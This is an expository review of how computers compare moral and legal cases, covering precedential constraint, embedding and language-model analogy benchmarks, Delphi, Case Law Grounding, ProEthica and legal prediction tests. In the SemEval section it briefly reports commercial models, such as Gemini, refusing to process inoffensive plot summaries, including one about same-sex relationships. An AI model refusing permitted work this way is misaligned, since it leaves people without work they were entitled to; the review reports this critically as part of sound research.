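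On this account, a decided case contains the reasons on each side, the outcome and the reason the decision-maker gave for it. The decision implies a ranking in which that reason outweighs the opposing reasons in the case taken together. A later decision may go either way, as long as the ranking it implies does not contradict those from earlier cases.

Suppose an ethics committee decides that Victor must tell his client, and gives the client's right to know about his inexperience as its reason. The case then contributes one ranking:

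```
{right to know}  >  {money, standing}
```

If the right to know outweighs money and standing together, it also outweighs either alone. Adding further reasons for telling cannot weaken it.

Now an accountant is about to prepare a type of tax return that she has never done before. Her client has the same right to know, and her only reason for silence is the fee. A decision in favour of silence would require

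```
{money}  >  {right to know}
```

which contradicts the ranking from Victor's case. The new case is therefore forced, and the accountant must tell.

Another lawyer has never filed a certain kind of emergency application, but nobody else can do it before midnight. If she mentions this, her frightened client may well back out and lose his home. She will also be paid. A decision in favour of silence could rely on preventing this loss:

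```
{preventing a serious loss}  >  {right to know}
```

Victor's case does not contradict this, because nobody in it stood to lose a home by being honest. The committee can distinguish the case, which means pointing to a relevant difference and deciding the other way. It can also follow the precedent and require her to tell. Either choice adds a new ranking to the library and constrains the next decision.

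The committee's stated reason determines which other cases its decision applies to. If it had told Victor to disclose because of both the right to know and the goodwill he would gain, the ranking would apply only where both reasons were present. It would not settle the accountant's case, which doesn't mention goodwill. If a verdict is stored without its reason, it is unclear which other cases it applies to.

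The method uses no similarity score, so a single precedent can settle a case even when the settings are very different, and a dozen loosely similar precedents cannot outvote it. This avoids a weakness of MoralDM's voting. As the library grows and more reasons are ranked, fewer cases remain open. *Closing the Loop* describes this as a narrowing of the range in which either answer is permitted.

Each decision constrains later ones, so a bad early decision forces others like it unless somebody has the authority to overrule it. A library collected from many people may also contain contradictory rankings from the start, so a program would need a further rule, such as forbidding any new contradiction.

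The simple version of the model also treats reasons as either present or absent. The accountant's fee counts as the same reason whether it is fifty pounds or enough to save her firm. An encoder can divide "money" into small and large sums, but must then decide which sums count as large. Truth-Teller's labels for strength at least record such differences. Particularists would also object that each reason always favours the same side in this model.

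### Advice or a verdict

McLaren designed Truth-Teller and SIROCCO to help people decide by supplying precedents and arguments. Neither program reaches a conclusion about what to do, which is left to the person responsible for the decision. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, he explains that ethical principles are too abstract to apply by deduction, that philosophers do not agree on which theory is best, and that turning any of the theories into a program requires simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. He also points out that the beliefs people bring to ethical decisions are varied, poorly understood and often tied to religion.

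This argument is more persuasive for an engineer with a week to think than for a machine that has to act. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson discuss robots that make their own decisions, such as those designed to assist elderly people, and note that even everyday situations can raise ethical dilemmas. A robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine must respond somehow when she refuses. Waiting for a person to read a comparison of similar cases is itself a choice, and possibly a harmful one. However, the Andersons say machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. They expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another.

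Advice also influences the outcome. A reader who relied on Truth-Teller's comparison of Victor and Terry would not learn from it that Sammie might be distressed, and would have no particular reason to suspect that anything was missing. An incomplete list of reasons can influence a decision as much as a wrong verdict can, but it is harder to check against what people think is right, and the decision will not be attributed to the program.

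A program could combine the two by using precedential constraint. It would give a verdict when earlier decisions force one, and otherwise present the reasons on both sides for a person to rank. *Closing the Loop* proposes a similar division for legal AI. Its system would certify the result where formal rules settle the matter. Where the law is open to interpretation, it would certify only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps follow from one another, leaving people free to dispute the premises.

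The program would still have to recognise which cases are open, and that depends on having all the reasons. If the person encoding the midnight application left out the client's home, the case would look exactly like the accountant's. The program would then report that precedent required the lawyer to tell, even though the committee had never ranked the reason that mattered most.

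## Comparing stories with language models

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO can compare only what somebody has encoded, while a language model can work from the stories' original wording. Software can use the model to turn each story into a list of numbers and then measure how close the lists are. It can also put the stories into a prompt and ask the model which are most alike.

### Distance between embeddings

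The list of numbers that stands for a text is its embedding. A neural network produces it, after learning from large amounts of text to give similar passages similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

```
cos(a, b) = (a1×b1 + a2×b2 + ... + an×bn) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Here *a* and *b* are two embeddings, pictured as arrows, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The numerator is the same calculation that MAC/FAC uses in its first stage, except that MAC/FAC's numbers count predicates. If an encoder writes `throw` in one case and `divert` in another, that stage finds no match between the two words, but their embeddings may be close together.

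This makes large libraries easy to search. A program computes an embedding for each stored story in advance. To search the 32,000 situations in SCRUPLES, it then computes one new embedding and does 32,000 short calculations, which an ordinary computer can finish in well under a second.

Each calculation produces a single number and does not record which parts of the stories correspond. The program therefore cannot draw a candidate inference, and nobody can check whether it matched the victim in one story with the victim in the other. Khojasteh and colleagues add that embeddings mainly capture surface meaning and often miss causes, roles and negation. The phrases "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" can score as similar because they share many words.

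### Asking which story is closer

In a direct comparison, the model reads the stories together, so its reading of one can depend on the other, as Chalmers and colleagues thought it should. The prompt can be simple. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) gave models a source story and two others and asked them to answer only "Story A" or "Story B".

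Every comparison takes a separate run of the model, so a program with a large library would probably use embeddings to make a shortlist first. Like MAC/FAC, it could miss the best precedent in that first stage.

A model can also list the correspondences it finds, but nothing requires it to follow them. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) points out that language models do not enforce the Structure Mapping Engine's rules about one-to-one matches and matching arguments.

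### The first large tests

Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *STORYANALOGY*, collected 24,388 pairs of very short stories, about 20 words each. Crowd workers rated each pair from 0 to 3 for the similarity of its entities and, separately, of its relations. The researchers combined the ratings into an analogy score:

analogy score = relation similarity / (1 + entity similarity)

In one pair, a stream becomes a river and a child becomes an adult. Its ratings were 2.8 for relations and 0.6 for entities, so it scored 1.75. Two stories about people with confused memories matched better on relations (3.0) but scored only 0.81 because their entities matched too (2.7).

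Embeddings tracked the analogy score very badly. For one of OpenAI's embedding models, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with entity similarity and 0.27 with relation similarity, but only 0.01 with the analogy score. This is partly because the score divides relation similarity by entity similarity, and a measure that rises with both ratings will not track their ratio. In a case library, there is no reason to penalise a precedent for sharing the new case's setting, so the correlation of 0.27 with relation similarity is more relevant here, though it is still low.

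Cheng and colleagues also set a multiple-choice test. In one question, acid in rainwater breaks down rock and plants grow in the rock. The best analogy is that salty water erodes metal and corals thrive on the metal. One wrong answer describes roots and plant acids breaking up rock, which shares the nouns but not the pattern. ChatGPT, then less than a year old, chose the best analogy about 30% of the time, compared with 85.7% for people and 25% for random guessing. It chose the wrong answer with similar nouns about 60% of the time.

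A model could also exploit a flaw in the test. Khojasteh and colleagues found that comparing the sentences' grammar is often enough to pick the right answer. In one question, the correct match for "The judge made a sentence for the crime" is "The doctor made a diagnosis of the disease", which has a similar structure. In their preliminary experiments, a crude comparison of sentence structure scored about 60%, twice what ChatGPT had scored.

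### Stories that share a proverb

*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) uses longer stories that crowd workers wrote to illustrate proverbs such as "no pain, no gain". Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Each of the 1,096 questions gives a story, an analogous story and a distractor. The analogy can be near, with similar characters, actions or settings, or far, with little in common on the surface. The distractors vary in the same way.

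In one hard question, a story about trouble at work ends in a reward. The right answer is a story about a couple who get through hard times and are about to reach their second anniversary. The distractor is also about trouble at work but ends in rejection.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
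|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
| Embeddings | 84.3 | 71.5 | 12.6 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 scored well below chance in the last column, which means it usually chose the look-alike. The two bomb cases pose the same difficulty when the train story is the other option.

The 1% score for embeddings is largely a product of how the researchers built the test. For each far analogy, they used Sentence-BERT, the embedding model in the table, to find the story with the same proverb that was farthest from the original. The same model was then very unlikely to pick that story as the closer one. The result does show that stories with the same message can have embeddings that are very far apart, so a search by distance could miss them.

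Sourati and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes explained correctly why one story matched and then chose the other, so its explanations were not a reliable guide to its answers. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved the models' results on far analogies but greatly reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on near ones.

### Changing the order and the wording

A model that compares stories by their structure should give the same answer whichever option comes first. Lewis and Mitchell tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using 18 problems that Gentner and two colleagues published in 1993.

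In one problem, Julius the mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to try them to find out, but cannot reach them. In the right answer, Cindy suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but cannot afford them. In the wrong answer, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and only then decides they are probably boring. The wrong answer has much the same events, but in a different causal order.

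GPT-4 solved all 18 problems when the right answer came first and 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the right answers often followed the source story sentence by sentence, so they rewrote those answers to remove this clue. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's from 78% to 70%. GPT-4's drop was five answers out of 36, and Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to measure the effect well.

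Inani and colleagues gave the original 18 problems to later models, listing the right answer first in exactly half of the runs. GPT-4o scored 82% and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models scored 85%, about the same as people. When the models first wrote themselves hints about what to look for, their scores rose to 89% and 92%.

One of these problems depends on a moral difference between two versions of a story. A teacher sets fire to the principal's office after the principal raises his own salary and refuses the teachers a rise. In the matching story, a sailor named McGhee also takes revenge for unfair treatment, blowing up his captain's cabin because the captain is going on holiday while the crew must stay aboard. In the other version, McGhee tries to blow up the cabin out of impatience, and the captain keeps the crew aboard afterwards to repair the ship.

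Even so, the problems may be easier than they look. Inani and colleagues found that comparing stories by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from BERT, a small language model from 2018, identified the right story in 78% of cases. This method does not match causes, so the wording must often favour the right answer, as Lewis and Mitchell suspected.

### The proverb stories as a ranking task

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the ARN stories in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. In preliminary experiments, they found that choosing between two stories had become trivially easy, so they gave each model a story and 20 candidates in random order and asked it to score every candidate from 0 to 10.

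The main measure was mean average precision. Suppose three candidates share the original's proverb, and the model ranks them first, second and fifth. The share of correct stories down to each of those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87, and averaging this over all the stories gives the final score. The table also shows how often a model scored a matching story above a non-matching one, where guessing would give 50%.

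| Method | Mean average precision | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 45% |

The small Llama models were in effect guessing. Classifiers that McGovern and colleagues trained on a Llama model's internal activity also reached only 0.35, so the problem was not just that the models encoded the right information but left it out of their answers. Cosine similarity between the model's embeddings scored 0.32.

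GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are much more advanced than the GPT-4 of 2023, and both are now about a year old. But the ranking scores combine near and far analogies, so they do not show how often a look-alike still ranks above a far analogy. The ARN stories have been public since 2023, and some may have been in the models' training data.

### Adding an explicit mapping

If language models read well but do not enforce a mapping, one remedy is to combine them with a program that does. In Khojasteh and colleagues' system, a program pairs the extracted events one-to-one and measures their similarity by their embeddings.

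On the raw events, this method did worse than guessing, choosing the right far analogy in ARN 24% of the time with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A one-to-one rule helps little if the individual matches still depend on shared words. Accuracy rose to between 46% and 47% when the model first replaced each event with a more general label, such as "work reward" for the offer of a raise. The same model scored 52% when asked to match the events itself, so neither method did much better or worse than guessing on far analogies.

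Another result casts some doubt on what these tests measure. Qwen got 88% of the near analogies right when it read the stories as sentences and compared their overall messages, but 52% when the prompt asked it to match the stories event by event. The model could apparently recognise that two stories had the same point without being able to identify which parts corresponded.

That may be enough for proverbs. But Khojasteh and colleagues note that two stories in ARN can be analogous even if they end in opposite ways, such as one about faithful children and one about unfaithful children. A program that applied the verdict on one story to the other would need to detect the reversal.

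### A competition on story similarity

The most detailed evidence comes from SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems from 44 teams had to decide which of two stories was more like a third. The stories were Wikipedia plot summaries of four to eight sentences. Annotators were told to consider the abstract theme, the course of action and the outcome, but not how much weight to give each.

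In the example for annotators, Anna loses her purse and cannot find it, and Dan finds and returns it. In one candidate story, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds and returns it. The second candidate is closer to Anna's story because somebody else solves the problem in both.

Two random plots usually have almost nothing in common, so the organisers had to search for suitable triples. They picked an anchor at random and ranked the other stories with an embedding model trained on narratives. To reduce the effect of shared names and wording, they subtracted part of the similarity that an ordinary embedding model found:

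score = story similarity − 0.5 × (sentence similarity)^α

with α set to 1.5 or 2. One candidate was the story with the highest score. The other came from around the 98th or 99th percentile, so it was also fairly similar. Two commercial language models then judged each triple, and the organisers kept only those on which the models disagreed.

At least two people judged each of 1,237 such triples, and the first two agreed on 831. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33. People chose whichever story came first 58% of the time. A third person settled 208 of the disagreements, and the organisers dropped the rest, leaving 1,039 triples.

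The table shows the main results. The direct systems and the embedding systems each faced 400 triples from the same pool.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| Counting shared words | 56 |
| Propp's plot functions | up to 63 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | 67 |
| Best embedding system | 72 |
| Best direct comparison | 78 |
| Vote of the 20 best direct systems | 79 |

One team built both winning systems. In *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Erana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a language model first judges each triple several times. If the answers mostly agree, the system uses the majority answer. Otherwise, it separates the stories into theme, action and outcome and compares each part. The team's best embeddings came from a summary of the course of action alone. The same team ran the test of Propp's list of plot steps.

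The embedding systems seem to have relied partly on genre. Systems whose embeddings grouped stories by genre also tended to score higher on similarity (a correlation of 0.67). Genre is a reasonable clue to plot, but a search that ranks other war stories highest for a war story could miss the right precedent if it is set in a hospital.

Some commercial models also refused to process certain summaries, although none of the material was overtly offensive. One participant reported that Google's Gemini had blocked a triple about same-sex relationships that described no sexual acts. Refusals could be a bigger problem for a library of moral cases, which would contain far more killing and abuse than these plots did.

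### How the selection affects the scores

The filter kept only triples on which two language models disagreed. Each question had two possible answers, so exactly one of the two models was right on each triple, and they averaged 50% on these triples however good they were overall. The 78% therefore does not mean that language models misjudge one pair of stories in five.

If each of the two models is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of all triples, and the filter will keep only those. A system that scored 78% on these, and answered the discarded triples as the two models did, would be right on about 95% of all triples. These figures are invented, but in pilot annotations without the filter, language models also did very well, and people were only slightly better.

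The filter also discards triples on which both models make the same mistake, so the competition provides little evidence about errors that many models share. A vote among models would not catch those errors either.

People also score lower on these triples, because triples on which two models disagree are often ambiguous. Hatzel and colleagues re-examined some of the triples that most systems got wrong and found no clear errors in the labels, only stories that one could reasonably judge either way. The agreement of 0.33 therefore applies to hard cases, and people would probably agree more about ordinary ones.

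Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single annotator is right 78% of the time, and conclude that the winning system was about as good as one person. But the two figures have different yardsticks. The annotator's 78% is an estimate of agreement with ideal labels, while the system's 78% is its agreement with the published labels, which Hatzel and colleagues think are at most 89% correct. If errors are independent, an annotator would match labels of that quality only

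0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11 = 0.72

or 72% of the time. By this reckoning, the winning system did better than a typical annotator. Erana and colleagues found the same when they annotated 39 sample triples again, since language models agreed with the published labels more often than the new human annotators did.

### Similar plots with different verdicts

A system could judge every one of these triples correctly and still confuse the two bomb cases. For example, the patio case could be the anchor, with the thrown-guest case and the train story as candidates. All three have the same theme, since somebody can sacrifice a few people to save more. In both bomb cases, the course of action also involves a bomb in a restaurant, a throw and a death, and the outcome is nine people alive and one dead. By the competition's definition, the thrown-guest case is therefore the closer story, even though its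 verdict is the opposite of the patio case's.

Proverbs do no better, because both bomb stories could illustrate "choose the lesser of two evils". A proverb sums up the point of a story, and two stories can have the same point even when the act is permissible in only one of them.

Stories with similar plots can call for different moral judgments. If Dan had stolen Anna's purse and brought it back because he was afraid of the police, Anna would still lose it, search for it and get it back from him. Most of the plot would match the original story, but few people would praise Dan. Khojasteh and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no layer for morality and leave this to future work.

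When a language model compares two stories directly, the person writing the prompt could ask a narrower question than which story is more similar, such as in which story the rescue depends on the victim's death. That person would already have to know that this difference matters, as Blass and Forbus did when they wrote a rule to detect harm used as a means.

A program could capture the same difference with embeddings by embedding only a sentence about how the harm comes about, just as Erana and colleagues embedded only the course of action. "One guest dies because the bomb lands near him" might then lie closer to the train story than to "one guest dies because his body shields the others". But a model would have to write the second sentence from a story that never mentions shielding.

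## Supplying a language model with decided cases

Someone who cannot say which difference between two stories matters may still be able to show it by giving a language model cases that already have verdicts. They can train the model on the cases, which adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its answers), or keep the cases in a library and put a few into the prompt whenever the model judges a new case.

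The choice matters most when a verdict looks wrong. Training blends the cases, which makes it very hard to tell which ones produced a particular answer, and correcting the answer usually means more training. With a library, people can see which precedents the model received and can remove one or change its verdict immediately.

### Delphi: judgements learned in training

The best-known system of the first kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgements (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Crowd workers in the United States, mostly white and educated, supplied the judgements. A user types a short description and Delphi returns a verdict. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing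 a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child".

The figure of 1.7 million overstates the number of separate cases. One of the sources, Moral Stories, contributed 144,000 examples, but *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that it contains 12,000 stories. Each story contains a norm, a situation, a character's intention, a moral and an immoral action, and the consequences of both. Delphi's training used the actions, situations and intentions but not the consequences.

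On examples kept out of training, Delphi's verdicts matched the crowd workers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on the same datasets and had learned how their annotators tended to answer. When trained on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi still reached 86.9%, about six percentage points below its score with the full training set.

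Members of the public soon found verdicts that were harder to defend. According to an article from Carnegie Council, Delphi's verdict on spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children was "okay", and it changed to "wasteful" only at $15 billion. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's developers acknowledged it handled unlawful acts poorly. They noted that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

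In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole task of training models to make ethical judgements. They argue that a system that answers "it's wrong" is telling its user what to do, whatever its developers intended, while a survey can simply report that most people disapprove. They also argue that an average of many people's judgements cannot replace the debate through which moral norms change. Some of the training labels aren't moral judgements. For example, drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is labelled "bad", but only as a matter of health.

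Jiang and colleagues present the examples as a record of what particular people thought, without endorsing it. They suggest combining such a model with explicit principles to correct shared prejudices. That doesn't really answer the first objection, because users still receive a verdict. A case library is open to the same objection, but it can show disagreement by keeping both judgements when two people judged the same situation differently, with a note of who made each.

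The same experiment includes a small test of the second approach. GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave the expected verdict 60.2% of the time without examples and 82.8% of the time when the prompt included solved examples. The second score was slightly higher than that of GPT-4, a much stronger model, without examples. This is direct evidence that supplying judged cases can improve a model's predictions of moral judgements. But examples also show a model what kind of answer to give, and it is unclear from the two scores how much of the gain came from that.

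### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, developed a fuller procedure for communities that make many similar decisions. It has three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** A program uses embeddings to find the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks which of them are precedents for the new case. The model sees one past case at a time, along with its decision, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant".
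3. **Decide.** The program adopts the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, it follows the closest case. If nothing was relevant, it follows the closest of all the retrieved cases.

In this procedure, a language model never gives its own verdict. The precedents are binding, in the sense that whoever selects them has no further say in the decision.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. One was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed a comment on the discussion site Reddit. The other was to predict how toxic people with a particular experience of online abuse had rated a social media post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither task tests moral verdicts. One of the Reddit communities, r/AmItheAsshole, exists to judge whether people have behaved badly, but the task there was still to predict which comments the moderators had removed.

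Baseline decisions relied on written rules, either the community's published guidelines or a list of signs of toxicity. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents. The human participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers, and the model was a version of GPT-4.

| Group whose decisions were predicted | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen abuse but not been a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
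| Toxicity: had seen abuse and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus moderators | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games moderators | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

In the four groups with significant results, then, precedents improved people's accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 points and the model's by 20.8 to 32.9.

These gains are large, but some of the samples were tiny. The r/Coronavirus result comes from one batch of ten comments. When Chen and Zhang ran the model on a larger set, precedents helped in every group, including r/AmItheAsshole (+13.3 points), but the gain for r/Coronavirus fell to 9.2 points.

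The rules were also a fairly weak baseline. Moderators often apply unwritten criteria, which their past decisions reflect. The largest gain, 32.9 points, was for r/Games, whose guidelines contain 27 detailed rules. The model did much worse with these rules than people did, so part of the gain reflects how badly it handled them.

It is also unclear how much the model's selection of precedents contributed. A program could skip that step and take a vote of all 15 retrieved cases. Chen and Zhang plot this simpler method's accuracy on their graphs, but they do not report a test of whether selecting precedents improves on it.

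### Binding precedents and longer lists

After marking the precedents, the human participants gave their own decisions, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had significantly improved accuracy, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions from rules. Chen and Zhang conclude that it matters whether precedents bind. The evidence is suggestive, but they compared binding and non-binding precedents only with rules, not with each other. They did not try non-binding precedents with the model because all the cases would not fit in its prompt.

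For r/AmItheAsshole the result was the reverse. Free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rules, while binding precedents made no significant difference. Comments there can describe personal conflicts at length and in detail, so a relevant past case may still have the wrong decision for the new one. This group's material is the most like a moral case, which is a reason to be cautious about binding precedents in moral judgement.

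Retrieving more cases improved accuracy up to a point that varied by group. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one of the toxicity groups and five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Results were erratic with only one or three cases. A binding method can also only reach a decision found in one of the retrieved cases, so a short list may exclude the right answer.

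### Building a case library with experts and the public

Reddit's moderators had already decided thousands of cases. For newer questions, such as what an AI system should say to a person who asks for legal advice, someone has to create a collection of decided cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to do this in *Case Repositories* and have tested parts of it.

The researchers began with 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kind of response would be appropriate, from refusing to answer to giving specific advice, and which facts affected their choice. For the game company, these facts included whether any users were children and whether the advertisers also collected data.

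GPT-4 then wrote variations of each case along one of these dimensions. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it for themselves, or collect it and share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of response would be, and correct any variations that make no sense.

Libraries of real cases often lack contrasts of this kind. A program that had seen ten versions of the patio case, each with one fact changed, would be more likely to learn which facts affect the verdict. However, GPT-4 changed more than one thing at a time. It also reworded the rest of the game company's story and replaced the open question at the end with a narrower one about privacy and advertising law. Any difference in how people rated the versions might therefore not be due to the advertisers.

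Feng and colleagues did not measure whether such a library improves a model's behaviour. The library's verdicts would also concern what an AI system should say, not whether the people in the story did the right thing.

### ProEthica and the engineering board

ProEthica, which continues the work of SIROCCO, uses the published decisions of the National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board as its precedents. It retrieves past cases by comparing embeddings and by using an ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and the relations between them (Rauch, 2025, *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*). With the ontology, two cases can match because both involve, for example, an engineer working beyond her competence. ProEthica also checks the language model's output against professional norms and a standard legal outline of facts, issues, rules, analysis and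 conclusion.

Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, set out the nine types of component that the language model extracts. They demonstrate them on Case 24-2, about an engineer who uses AI in design work:

| Component | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 4 | engineer, client |
| States | 16 | the engineer lacks competence in AI |
| Resources | 29 | a section of the code of ethics |
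| Principles | 18 | public safety is paramount |
| Obligations | 18 | verify designs that AI has generated |
| Constraints | 18 | cannot certify work beyond one's competence |
| Capabilities | 20 | can hire specialists |
| Events | 3 | the client requests an AI design |
| Actions | 7 | uses AI without verifying the result |

A person reviews the components after each round of extraction. The system then looks for conflicts between obligations, such as delivering on time and checking the work, and lists things the engineer could have done instead. The final display includes a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

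This description is much richer than the chronologies that people typed into SIROCCO, and it takes less work to produce. But the text of Case 24-2 includes the board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. The model may therefore have taken some of the obligations and conflicts from the board's reasoning, which a new case would not include. One of the extracted causal links, from lacking competence to violating an obligation, is already a moral judgement.

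Neither paper reports how accurate ProEthica is. Rauch says that in early tests it found relevant precedents and agreed with professional standards better than a language model alone did, but gives no figures and says a comparison with experts' answers is still being prepared. The 2026 paper demonstrates the system on one case.

### A legal test with seven models

Better measurements come from law. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked language models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of the right to freedom of assembly in each of 13 cases. They tested seven model configurations (two of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning) and varied what each received besides a summary of the facts.

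The models received material from the Court's own guide to its case law, which explains the legal tests and cites earlier decisions, but they did not receive those decisions in full. In one version of the experiment, a program retrieved passages similar to the new case. In another, it followed links in a graph of legal concepts, questions and rulings. In a third, GPT-5 first combined both kinds of material into an outline of the questions to answer and the precedents to consider. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

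| Model | Facts only | Similar passages | Concept graph | Combined outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 100 | 87 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 77 | 62 | 85 | 100 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 85 | 54 | 85 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Average | 73 | 80 | 87 | 96 |

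Explaining the Court's sequence of legal questions without retrieving anything raised the average by two points, which was not significant. Retrieved material helped more, and it helped most when it was organised first.

Contrary to the average result, GPT-5 with high reasoning did worse when it received similar passages. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 54%, or from about 11 correct cases to 7. By the researchers' measure, the passages contained more irrelevant material than the concept graph did, which may have misled the model. The study does not establish the cause, but it shows that a strong model can do worse with retrieved legal material than without it.

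The test used only 13 cases, all about one right, so each case counts for almost eight percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o finished training before the Court decided the cases, but the other models may have been trained on the decisions. The retrieved material could have revealed outcomes even to the older two, because the guide was a 2025 edition and may discuss some of the test cases. GPT-5 wrote the combined outline that all the models used. It was instructed to leave out any prediction, but if its training data included the decisions, it could still have emphasised the questions that decided the cases.

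### Leaving the last step to a program

In the Court study, the language model made the final decision. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) instead used a logical program to make the final decision, and tested this method on invented credit card applications.

The program starts from a default decision, such as refusing the card. A precedent with the opposite decision overturns the default if the new case has every feature of that precedent. A more specific precedent can then overturn the first. Suppose a bank refused one applicant with a short credit history, but approved another with a short credit history, a low income and a long record of steady work. A new applicant with all three features gets a card, because the second precedent is more specific. An applicant with a short credit history and a good relationship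 with the bank is refused, because only the first precedent applies.

Older systems needed somebody to list the features of every stored case. Here the stored cases remain in ordinary prose. A language model reads each one, judges whether the new applicant's features cover it, and extracts the features it finds. The comparison was with a single prompt that contained all the cases, with or without instructions to follow the same procedure. These are GPT-4o's results, in per cent, when the default was to refuse:

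| Features in the new case | Program decides | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 24 | 54 | 64 |
| 8 of 10 | 74 | 46 | 52 |
| 10 of 10 | 98 | 18 | 28 |

"Correct" here means the decision the logical method would reach if every feature were right, so the test measures whether a system follows the method, not whether the decision is fair.

The language model tended to call too many precedents relevant. This bias is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern than Fungwacharakorn and colleagues' conclusion that logical reasoning becomes more important as cases become more complex. When the new case has all ten features, every precedent is relevant, so the bias does no harm. When it has six, only about one precedent in 16 is relevant, and the program receives a list of mostly irrelevant cases. If the stored decisions were evenly split, always giving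 the default answer would have been right roughly 70% of the time with six features, compared with the program's 24%.

The program was very reliable when it had the right precedents, whereas the single prompt got worse, which is a good reason to let a program do the last step. But real moral cases are closer to the six-feature condition, since most cases in a large library are irrelevant to any given new one.

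### How a precedent produces the wrong verdict

The bomb cases show how irrelevant precedents and copied verdicts can together produce a wrong answer. Suppose a library contains the thrown-guest case, with the verdict "do not act", and the train story, with the verdict "act". The new case is the bomb that somebody could throw onto the patio. In Case Law Grounding, the embeddings would probably place the thrown-guest case closest to it. The prompt describes a past decision as relevant if the new case "exhibits some similarities" to the old one, so a model could reasonably select both. The vote would then be tied, and the program would break the tie by copying the closer case's verdict, "do not act", which is wrong here.

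A stricter prompt might prevent this. Chen and Zhang's definition of a precedent is stricter than the prompt, since it requires circumstances similar enough to support the same decision. But to apply that definition to the bomb cases, the model has to identify that the rescue depends on the victim's body in only one of them. More precedents would help only if most of those the model selected had the right verdict. For example, a second story about diverting a train would correct the result, but adding a second one about a human shield in a restaurant would reverse it again.

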